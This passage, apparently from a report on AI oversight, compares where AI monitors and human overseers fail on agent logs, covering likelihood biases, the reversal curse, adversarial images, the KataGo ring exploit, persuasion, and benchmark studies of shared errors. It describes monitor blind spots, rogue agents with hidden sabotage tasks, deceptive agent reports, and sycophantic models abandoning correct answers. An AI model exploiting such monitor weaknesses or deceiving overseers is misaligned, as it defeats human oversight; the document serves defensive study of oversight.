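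To test the prediction, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a second set by replacing some of the words with unlikely ones, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. They then encoded all three sets with the same cipher. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

They also replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similar but implausible one. When the coded message asked whether people were building "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own", and in another message it changed "otters" to "others". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the expected word more often than the correct one in these sentences. A monitor that has to list the destination of every transfer could similarly replace an odd server name with the familiar name it resembles.

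How common a task is also affects accuracy. McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that are about equally complex, where one appears more often in internet text than the other. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on each task.

| Task | First version | Second version | Which is more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a word from the first or second letters of other words | 76% | 3% | First |
| Sort words in alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order | 80% | 32% | First |
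| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32, or multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% | First |
| Sort numbers in ascending or descending order | 82% | 80% | About equal |

The first formula in the third row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples of it are very common. The last row compares ascending and descending order, which people mention about equally often. GPT-4 did about equally well at both, which suggests that the gap in sorting words comes from how common each task is, not from a general difficulty with reverse order.

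These results are from 2023. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It formed words from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time, so the gap had almost disappeared. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap between the two ways of sorting words also returned when the researchers made the task harder by using only words that began with "i".

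Current reasoning models may score close to 100% on all of these tasks, but likelihood could still affect them. On the task with first and second letters, o1-preview used far more tokens for the rare version even though it was almost equally accurate on both. A company could likewise compare how many tokens its monitor uses on different kinds of logs. If the monitor uses far more on one kind than on another that looks equally simple, it may start to make errors on the first kind when those logs get harder.

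### Facts that work in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described another effect of learning to predict text from left to right. A model that has learned "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". The researchers invented celebrities so that no model could already know the facts, and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they then gave the description and asked for the name, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

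The training method strongly affects how well a model does on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict the next token, with GLM, which learns to fill in missing passages and so sees text on both sides of a gap. On one reversal task, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got 0%. Changing Llama's training raised its score by about 70 points.

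Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare in text and a rare fact may never appear in both orders. They propose training models on reversed text as well, keeping names and similar strings intact.

The reversal curse affects facts that a model has to remember from training. If both halves of a fact are in the log, the monitor can usually connect them in either direction. But a news report in its training text might have said "the server that the thieves used was Marlow-7". When the name Marlow-7 appears in the company's log, the monitor may not recall that thieves used that server. It could if the report had put the name first. A search tool would help because it finds the report with the name and description in either order.

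### How far people share these failures

People also overlook letters. In 1976, the psychologist Alice Healy asked readers to mark every "t" in a passage, and they missed it especially often in the word "the". She concluded that people read very common words in units larger than letters, which seem very similar to a language model's tokens.

However, people and models seem to find different words difficult. Readers overlook letters in short, common words, which are usually single tokens, while Larni and colleagues' models counted the characters in single-token words almost perfectly. The tasks were different, though, since Healy's readers were searching running text. A reader can also go back and look at each letter, whereas a model can do something similar only by writing the letters out, which it may do incorrectly.

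Human memory also favours one direction, though less strongly. Most people recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and many language learners recognise foreign words that they could not have produced themselves. But somebody who has just learned about Daphne Barrington and then hears the title of her film may well remember her name, whereas the models did no better than chance. The comparison isn't strict, because we wouldn't expect a person to do as well with a sentence read once among millions.

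Models err most like people when they replace the correct word with a more expected one. McCoy and colleagues tested no people, but they suspect that people decoding the message about the "owl" would also write "own". They cite an experiment in which people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. They expect likelihood to influence people less in most of the other tasks in the study, because a person who can decode one cipher can apply the same method to another.

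For the company, an odd server name that resembles a familiar one is therefore more worrying than a glitch token, because the overseer and the monitor may both misread it as the name they expect. If the odd name doesn't resemble a familiar one, the overseer has nothing to mistake it for.

### Whether people can predict a model's failures

An overseer who knew where the monitor was likely to fail could read those logs more carefully. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people form expectations about where a model will succeed or fail. Survey respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks, ranging from school chemistry to law and logic puzzles.

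Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on these examples to predict when people change their estimates, and used it to stand in for people in a test of eight larger models. They scored each estimate as follows:

score = y·b + α·(1 − y)·(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the estimated probability that it was right, and α is the importance of doubting wrong answers relative to trusting right ones. An α of 1 suits somebody who relies on a model when they are at least 50% sure its answer will be right, and an α of 99 suits somebody who has to be at least 99% sure. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models for the first person (0.569) and lowest for the second (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence when mistakes are costly. But all eight scores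 for the second person were between 0.379 and 0.392, so GPT-4 was only slightly worse than the rest.

*Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), MIT's summary of the study, reports that people were good at predicting whether another person would answer a related question correctly, but much worse at predicting this for a model. This comparison is most relevant to whether models fail where people do, but it comes from a small additional test with two tasks, 585 pairs of questions and answers from 15 people. The respondents knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and people have had more practice with language models since.

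In one example from the main study, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position Claire was playing after several footballers had swapped places, then got an almost identical question about Alice wrong. The error was surprising because seeing the first answer had made people more confident about the second. An overseer who sees the monitor interpret a complicated log correctly could make the same mistake and skim the next simple log.

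If models failed on the same questions as people, people should have predicted these failures better, given their experience with each other. Their poor predictions are mildly encouraging for the company, because they suggest that the monitor will miss some things in logs the overseer finds easy. The poor predictions also mean the overseer cannot save effort by reading only the logs that look hard for the monitor.

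### Failures that models share with each other

Replacing the overseer with a second monitor could make the company worse at catching the errors in this section, because both monitors may be prone to them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the same tokenizer, so any string that is a single opaque token for one is also a single opaque token for the other. Models from different developers also learn from much of the same internet text, so an answer that is unlikely for one is probably unlikely for the others. All seven of Uzan and Pinter's models did worse on longer words, and all six models in the 2024 study by McCoy and colleagues did better when the answer was likely. These results show that models share weaknesses, but not how often two models fail on the same item.

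A different tokenizer would remove some of the overlap. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between four and nine tokens depending on the model, so a string that is a glitch token for one monitor may be split into several ordinary tokens for another. But a rare server name would still be rare in the training text. If both monitors tend to replace it with a more likely name, they can give the company matching verdicts based on the same wrong destination. A person who checks the name character by character can still catch the error.

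## Inputs built to cause errors, in machines and in people

The errors covered so far mostly occur on puzzles, questions and logs that nobody designed to defeat a particular model. An adversarial input is one that somebody has searched for or built to make a system err. If inputs that mislead the monitor don't affect the overseer, the overseer is most useful when somebody is trying to mislead the monitor. The clearest evidence on this comes from pictures and the board game Go.

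### How tiny changes add up

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "cat" or "dog". It receives the picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in all. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the picture "cat" if the total is above zero.

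Suppose an attacker can change each number by at most a small amount, ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score up, and the total shift is

shift = ε · Σ|w_i| = ε · n · m

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. Let m be 0.01 and ε be 2/255, which is two of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest value of a colour. The shift is then 2/255 × 150,528 × 0.01, or about 11.8. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a picture with a score of −5 has a 0.7% chance of being a cat. After the change, its score is 6.8 and the chance is 99.9%.

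Random changes of the same size barely move the score, because about half push it up and half push it down. If every weight has a size of 0.01, random changes typically shift the score by about 0.03, nearly 400 times less than deliberate changes do. A classifier can therefore classify noisy pictures well and still fail on a picture designed to fool it.

This explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Most classifiers are neural networks with many layers, so they have no single list of weights to read off. But one can calculate the gradient, which shows how the network's error would change if each input number rose slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues put the sign of the gradient in place of the sign of the weight:

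change to the picture = ε · sign(gradient of the error)

They tried this on handwritten digits, changing pixels by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. One of their networks misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read them easily. For photographs, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports an error rate of about 63% to 69% for changes of 2 to 32 steps.

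The explanation assumes that a network's output changes at a nearly constant rate as the picture changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracking the output as an ordinary picture was gradually changed into its altered version. The rate changed more often in that direction than in a random one, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. So the sum above is exact for the simple classifier but only roughly explains why deep networks fail.

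### Why one input misleads several models

A picture built to mislead one network often misleads others too, even if they have a different design or were trained on different pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights also roughly lines up with another's.

They also tested whether a group of networks would resist altered digits better than a single network. They trained twelve that differed only in the random choices made during training, and averaged their answers. When they altered digits to fool just one of the twelve, the averaged answer was still wrong 87.9% of the time. The networks were small and the alterations were large, but the result suggests that a company may get little protection from buying several similar monitors.

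Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a different reason for transfer. A feature, in their sense, is any number one can calculate from a picture, such as how furry the animal looks. Let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let f(x) be the value of the feature for picture x. They divide the features that help with classification according to how they respond to small changes δ:

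useful: the average of y · f(x) is above zero

robust: the average of y · f(x + δ) is above zero even for the worst δ allowed

Furriness is probably a robust sign of a cat, because changing each pixel slightly won't make a cat look hairless. A faint pattern of pixels might also be more common in photographs of cats, but a small change could remove or reverse it. Training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the right answer, so the network will use the faint pattern as readily as the fur. People don't see the pattern, so it can't mislead them.

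To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a set of training pictures that looked mislabelled:

1. They took a photograph, for example of a dog, and altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
2. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although it still looked like a dog to a person.
3. They trained a new network only on photographs like this, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

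In one version, each category always received the same wrong label, so everything a person could see in the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly in a ten-category test, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. It must have learned the correct categories from features that people don't notice.

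The experiment also supports Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer, which is that an attack on invisible features works against both of two models if both rely on those features. They trained five network designs on these odd pictures. The designs that learned most from the pictures were also the ones most often fooled by adversarial pictures built against the original network.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks on predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged that such bugs might exist, and cited an attack deliberately built not to transfer to other models. A second monitor would often catch an input that exploits a bug in the first, but it would do much worse against an attack on features that both had learned from similar data.

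### A weak Go player that beats a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any person. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start and had studied it for months. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he said he was unsure he could win consistently.

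A much weaker player can beat KataGo without a head start. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the "adversary", solely to defeat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

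The adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary is so bad at Go that human amateurs beat it.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. A person would see the danger and avoid it, but KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

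One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, the expert beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anybody.

Other strong Go programs have the same weakness, and people have used the trick to beat several of them. But the adversarial program, which was trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. So the moves that exploit the weakness in one program seldom work unchanged in another. Similarly, if a company uses two monitors, an input built to fool one might fail against the other, but a slightly different input might succeed.

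KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. The second defence trained KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, so that it kept learning from new attacks. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and with one figure from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

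| Program attacked | Positions examined per move | Games won by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence based on training worked well against the attacks it had covered. The final network from the nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, but new adversaries then beat it with a differently shaped ring. These variations look much the same to people, who can counter them equally easily, but KataGo did not learn the general idea. The defences still made attacks take more computation and succeed less reliably. One adversary beat the nine-round network in 81%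 of games when the network examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when the network examined 4,096.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so later versions of KataGo may do better. Tseng and colleagues think training KataGo on much larger collections of attacks, or against varied opponents instead of copies of itself, might eventually remove the weakness.

For the company, the Go case is the strongest argument for keeping a human overseer. An amateur who loses to KataGo almost every time can still recognise the trap that the adversary uses to beat it, and so is right in the games where KataGo is being exploited. But an amateur watching KataGo play would also object to many excellent moves, and in the company's case those objections would be false alarms.

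### Whether people are immune to adversarial pictures

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, looked for adversarial pictures that affect people. Nobody can calculate a gradient for a human brain, so they took ten networks, blurred their input as the eye does, and built pictures that misled all ten at once, hoping the pictures would also mislead people. They showed each picture to 38 participants for about 63 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

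The changes were large enough to see, at up to 32 of the 255 steps, so they might have caused errors just by spoiling the picture. To check for this, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures with the same pattern of changes flipped upside down. The flipped pattern adds as much noise but mostly doesn't mislead networks. The study found that the adversarial changes influenced what people saw.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), participants' error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% interval) with the adversarial pictures than with the upside-down version. This experiment has the same design and number of participants as the one from 2018, and the two teams overlap, so the results may not be independent confirmations. When participants had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they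 still made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures, compared with 8.9% of the others. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the changes may have caused some of these errors by covering up important details.

They therefore ran three more experiments with smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps. Each had nearly 400 participants and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In two of the experiments, the photograph showed something else, so neither version was a good answer. People chose the version that the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance there, and 3 to 5 points more often in the third experiment. The effect grew as the changes got larger.

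An effect of 6 points means that people picked the networks' choice about 56 times out of 100 instead of 50. This suggests that people are slightly sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, but not that they would mistake the object for a cat. The same changes usually reverse a network's answer. If people and networks also differed this much in reading logs, the human overseer would catch most of what such an attack got past the monitor.

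Even this small overlap may depend on the choice of pictures. An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, examined other sets of adversarial pictures and found that people's agreement with networks was weak and varied greatly between participants and pictures. Agreement fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the answer choices. The study was a response to work such as *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, in which Zhou and Firestone found that people can often guess which wrong label a machine will give. But guessing a machine's mistake is different from making it, and an overseer who could guess a monitor's mistakes would be better placed to correct them.

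People are probably still vulnerable to some adversarial inputs. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and others that any classifier, human or machine, has adversarial inputs if it sometimes errs on ordinary variation and its inputs are complex enough. People do make such errors, so pictures that reliably mislead them probably exist near ordinary ones. These may differ from the pictures that mislead networks, and they are much harder to find because researchers don't have access to the brain's equivalent of a gradient.

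### Persuasion, false identity and social pressure

Words are a more practical way to mislead people than altered images. A persuader in conversation can try an argument, see how the other person responds and adjust, which is a crude form of the search used to find adversarial images. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers.

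The 19 canvassers worked for a British firm, and half of them had held about 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers. They shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. The gap was wider for donations to charity, which AI raised by 16.6 to 26.0 points over a control group (95% interval), compared with 6.6 points for the canvassers.

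Participants also rated their conversation partners on seven ways of encouraging people to give, such as stirring emotions, building on earlier commitments and explaining what a donation would achieve. They rated AI higher on all seven, but these ratings can't show which ones caused the donations.

Being persuaded is not in itself an error, since somebody who gives to charity after learning what the money does may have made a better decision. The study shows how far AI can persuade people, but the company would need to know how often AI can get them to change a right verdict to a wrong one. An overseer who only reads a log is less exposed to persuasion than somebody in a conversation, because the agent can't adjust its argument to the overseer's replies.

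False identities have caused clearer errors. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger who claimed to be a doctor telephoned 22 nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. All but one were on their way to give it when the researchers stopped them. In a later experiment, nurses knew the drug and could consult colleagues, and most did not comply.

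Social pressure can mislead people even about what is in front of them. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines was as long as a fourth, a question people almost never get wrong when alone. When a group of actors first gave the same wrong answer, participants agreed with it about a third of the time.

### Whether models yield to the same appeals

Models seem to yield to some of the appeals that work on people. Schneier and Sanders list posing as somebody else among the tricks that work on both. In 2025, Lennart Meincke and colleagues tried classic persuasion techniques on GPT-4o mini, including appeals to authority and to what others do. The model complied with requests it should have refused in 72% of conversations, compared with 33% when the wording was neutral. Something like Asch's result also appears in ordinary question answering. Mrinank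 Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI assistants often gave up a correct answer when the user merely questioned it.

These were older models, and neither team tested people on the same requests or questions. The results therefore show that people and models share a kind of weakness, but not how often the same appeal would mislead both a person and a model about the same case. Still, shared errors seem more likely here than with adversarial pictures, which exploit features that people barely notice. Models learned to respond to authority and disagreement from human text, and probably also from human raters who liked agreeable answers.

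Under Littlewood and Miller's formula, content that misleads both the monitor and the human reader causes more joint misses than content that misleads only the monitor, even if each reader misses the same total number of logs in both cases. Joint misses could rise further if the agent knew both readers' blind spots, which a later section considers.

The company can protect both readers from false claims about who approved something in the same way. When a log states that a manager approved a transfer, someone can look for the approval in a record the agent cannot edit. This check works whether or not either reader found the statement convincing. A persuasive argument that the transfer was harmless is harder to check, because no record can show whether the argument is good.

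## Human and model errors on the same items

People and models both show anchoring bias, and only models regularly miscount letters, but the company can't infer from this how many logs of rogue behavior both of its readers will miss. Several teams have tested people and models on the same items, though mostly on items that look little like an agent's log.

### A test with 3,957 items

Shi and colleagues compared people and models on 3,957 items from eight datasets related to AI safety. Some items require a verdict, such as whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, and others require a fact or a choice between two replies. Three people judged each item unaided, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. Six others judged it with one of two kinds of AI assistance. In all, 416 people made 35,613 judgements. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview,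 answered the same items.

Unaided people got 62.5% of the items right and Sonnet got 65.3%.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the items. That is well above the 13% expected if their errors were independent, but well below the 34.7% expected if people had missed every item Sonnet missed. People were right on 62.5% of all items but on only 37% of those Sonnet got wrong.

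A second model would have corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors than people. On the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues kept for testing, people and Gemini were almost equally accurate (64.6% and 64.9%), but people corrected 37% of Sonnet's errors and Gemini 24%. The error correlation φ was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between the two models. The company has one overseer instead of three, but that seems to make little difference here. Single raters were less accurate than groups of three, yet they corrected about 35% of Sonnet's errors, partly because a vote sometimes overrules the one person who is right.

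The overlap varied widely between tasks. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracies that Shi and colleagues report for each dataset.

| Task (dataset) | Items | People right | Sonnet right | Sonnet's errors that people corrected | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this agent's log suspicious? (SHADE-Arena) | 106 | 60% | 69% | 52% | 0.12 |
| Should a household robot do this? (SafeAgentBench) | 511 | 85% | 78% | 46% | 0.57 |
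| Is this AI's message deceptive? (Liars' Bench) | 371 | 47% | 47% | 28% | 0.41 |
| Questions of fact (FACTS) | 240 | 80% | 81% | 53% | 0.33 |
| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 1,227 | 71% | 73% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Which reply did the user prefer? (Attune) | 412 | 46% | 53% | 36% | 0.18 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Safety) | 238 | 40% | 49% | 22% | 0.37 |
| When should groups be treated differently? (Diff-Aware) | 58 | 38% | 84% | 44% | −0.06 |

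The average φ within datasets, weighted by size, is still 0.38, so mixing easy and hard tasks, which can raise φ by itself, explains little here. SHADE-Arena is the dataset closest to the company's problem. Its logs come from AI agents doing office-type work, some with a hidden harmful side task. People corrected 17 of Sonnet's 33 errors on these logs, and φ was close to zero. That is encouraging, but with 106 logs the true φ could easily be much higher or lower.

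Some of the shared errors may be errors in the answer key. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets in which at least 90% of the labels were right, and where a label is wrong, a person and a model can both judge correctly and be marked wrong. They describe a SHADE-Arena log in which the model correctly said that the agent had sent data out, but the label was different. The label apparently recorded whether the hidden task succeeded, so an agent that tried and failed would count as innocent. On Liars' Bench, people and Sonnet both did worse than chance. Kieron Kretschmar and others, who built the benchmark, deliberately included lies that neither a person nor a model can identify from the conversation alone.

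A few months earlier, an overlapping team compared more than 420 people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about long texts, specialist knowledge, facts and deception (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*). People got 49.9% of the test items right and the model got 68.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on just 8.9% of items, against 12.7% for Shi and colleagues, so there was less room for people to correct the model.

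This doesn't mean the errors overlapped more, because the figures from Xu and colleagues imply a φ of about 0.29, lower than 0.41. Their raters corrected fewer errors mainly because they were less accurate overall. In both studies, people caught the model's errors at a little under 60% of their usual rate (29% instead of 50% in the earlier study, and 37% instead of 62.5% in the later one). If the company's overseer behaved similarly and caught 80% of all guilty logs, they might catch fewer than half of those the monitor misses. This is a rough guide at best, because both studies pool guilty and innocent cases.

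### Misses and false alarms

Only corrections on guilty cases catch a rogue agent, and the tasks differ sharply in how many of these they produce. In SafeAgentBench, an unsafe instruction corresponds to a guilty case, and accepting one is a miss. Among the short instructions that name specific objects and actions, Shi and colleagues found 48 unsafe ones that people refused and Sonnet accepted, and only 2 that Sonnet refused and people accepted. People also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, and accepted 1 that Sonnet refused. Stopping the robot whenever either people or Sonnet objected would therefore have caught 48 more unsafe instructions than Sonnet alone, but with 15 more false alarms.

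Asking Sonnet again would not have helped much, because it gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 unsafe instructions that people got right. People probably did well because they have spent their lives around stoves and knives. But the margin depends on the model, since people beat Gemini by only 20 to 8 on the unsafe instructions. It also depends on only 11 raters, who provided all the unaided judgements in this dataset.

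The pattern reversed for one kind of item in Liars' Bench. In these items, an AI agent trades shares after an insider tip and then reports to its manager, and the judge decides whether the report is deceptive. People cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet flagged and flagged only 2 that Sonnet cleared. But Sonnet and Gemini each caught 4 deceptive reports that people cleared, and people caught none that either model cleared.

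The Liars' Bench raters are like Anna, the overseer who caught none of the rogue agents that the monitor missed, so they would have added nothing to the company's protection. The raters of the household instructions are more like Ben, who caught some of those agents. Yet φ over all items is higher for the household instructions (0.57) than for Liars' Bench (0.41), so a company that compared only these two numbers would have wrongly expected its overseer to help more on Liars' Bench. Shi and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for the agent logs in SHADE-Arena, where it would be most useful.

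Xu and colleagues found that people reading such logs spotted warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while GPT-5-mini was better at catching sabotage hidden in routine operations. In a dataset of conversations, people noticed social manipulation and the model detected technical threats. These results suggest that the monitor would do better than the overseer on the password transfer, which looks like routine work. The overseer might do better if the agent instead wrote to an employee and charmed them into sending the file.

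That division of labour is plausible but may not be stable. Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written instructions for GPT-5.4-mini and asked it to choose between the human answer and the AI answer, seeing only the question. On average, it did no better than always using the AI answer. Raters' accuracy on the SHADE-Arena logs also differed between the two studies, at 60% in the later one and 42% in the earlier one, although the earlier figure covers only 64 logs.

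In the three deception datasets that Xu and colleagues used, the model was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. With a monitor like that, a company could not safely save its overseer's time by passing on only the logs the monitor is unsure about. The overseer would have to read every log, as this company's overseer does.

### Experts and stronger models

The raters in both studies were members of the public recruited online. The company's overseer would know what its backups normally look like and which servers it uses, so might notice things that these raters could not. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller and colleagues, 2025) gave physicians and language models the same 2,133 written cases. According to Amoei and colleagues, the study found that physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors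 differed from each other. This matches the order of the φ values of 0.41 and 0.60, but with trained people.

But training does not make the errors independent. Amoei and colleagues also cite a 2024 breast screening study by Jiang and others, in which lesions that radiologists found hard to diagnose were hard for AI too. A faint shadow on an X-ray is hard for both to detect, just as a log that leaves out the decisive detail is equally uninformative to an expert and a monitor.

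The choice of tasks may have made people look more useful than they would be in practice. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so they kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in programs because the model got 95.8% right, and a test about cheating on assigned tasks because it got 96% right. Both tests are close to what a monitor would have to do. If the company's monitor is that accurate, only about 4% of its verdicts are wrong, so its overseer cannot correct 12.7% of them. The overseer's usefulness then depends on whether a person would catch the few remaining misses.

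Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview were also not the strongest models available, but a set of Dutch word puzzles allows a comparison with a much more capable one. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) gave people and models three clues to different meanings of one word. The answer to one puzzle is "advocaat", which is a football coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog and the Dutch word for a lawyer. Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles, and on average they solved 54%.

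The table compares an OpenAI model from April 2025 with one from 2026 at its highest reasoning setting. The last two rows follow from the models' accuracy on puzzles that none, one, two or all three of the people solved.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 59.2% | 88.8% |
| Solved, of the 43 that nobody solved | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| Solved, of the 57 that everybody solved | 78.9% | 95.3% |
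| Model's errors that a single person would correct | 38% | 29% |
| φ with a single person | 0.27 | 0.18 |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the 43 puzzles that none of the three people solved, so it isn't limited by what people find hard. But more than half of its remaining errors were on those 43 puzzles. A person would correct a smaller share of its errors than of GPT-4.1's, even though φ is lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. These real data show the same pattern as the invented comparison of a weaker and a stronger model in the discussion of logical fallacies.

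GPT-5.6 Sol got only about 22 puzzles wrong, which is a small sample. Failing to find a word is also different from wrongly clearing a log. Van Noord and Voors examined one person's 79 wrong answers and found that 47 were blank, so the person usually knew that they had failed. An overseer who is stuck on a log can say so and ask for help, which is much less dangerous than giving a confident wrong verdict.

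In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues compared the errors of more than a hundred language models and found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. Their measure adjusts for accuracy, as Cohen's kappa does. They also found that models grading other models' answers favour those whose mistakes resemble their own. If the company's agent and monitor are both strong models, the monitor may therefore be too ready to accept the agent's reasoning, and a second monitor would probably share some of that leniency.

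The φ of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini is consistent with this, though a single pair cannot show a trend. People also may not remain as different from models as they are now. The Dutch puzzles suggest that a very capable model's remaining errors may increasingly be ones that nobody can correct.

### Forecasts and multiple-choice answers

Two other studies measure something different, though they seem at first to show much closer agreement between human and model errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.22 on 43 social science experiments, where the task was to predict the size of the effect researchers would find.

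An error here is the signed difference between a forecast and the outcome. When an event happens, every forecast below 100% was too low, and when it doesn't, every forecast above 0% was too high. If one forecaster answers 40% to every question and another answers 60%, the correlation between their errors is therefore 1. But if they had to answer yes or no, the first would always say no and the second would always say yes. They would never be wrong on the same question, and φ between their mistakes would be −1. A correlation of 0.96 between forecasting errors is thus compatible with almost any overlap in yes-or-no answers.

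The ForecastBench figures are also puzzling because the average squared errors are so high, at 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the model. If forecasts run from 0 to 1 and outcomes are either 0 or 1, always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is much better. Until someone explains this, the 0.22 from the social science experiments is the safer result, and it suggests only a modest overlap.

Byun and Wilder also worked out when a person can safely use a model's forecast without knowing how accurate the model is. If the model's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from the person's, any reliable link between its forecasts and the truth guarantees an improvement. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee requires a better model or a less accurate person. This result applies to someone who has to combine two numbers into one. The company doesn't combine its verdicts,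 so its overseer can help even when φ is positive.

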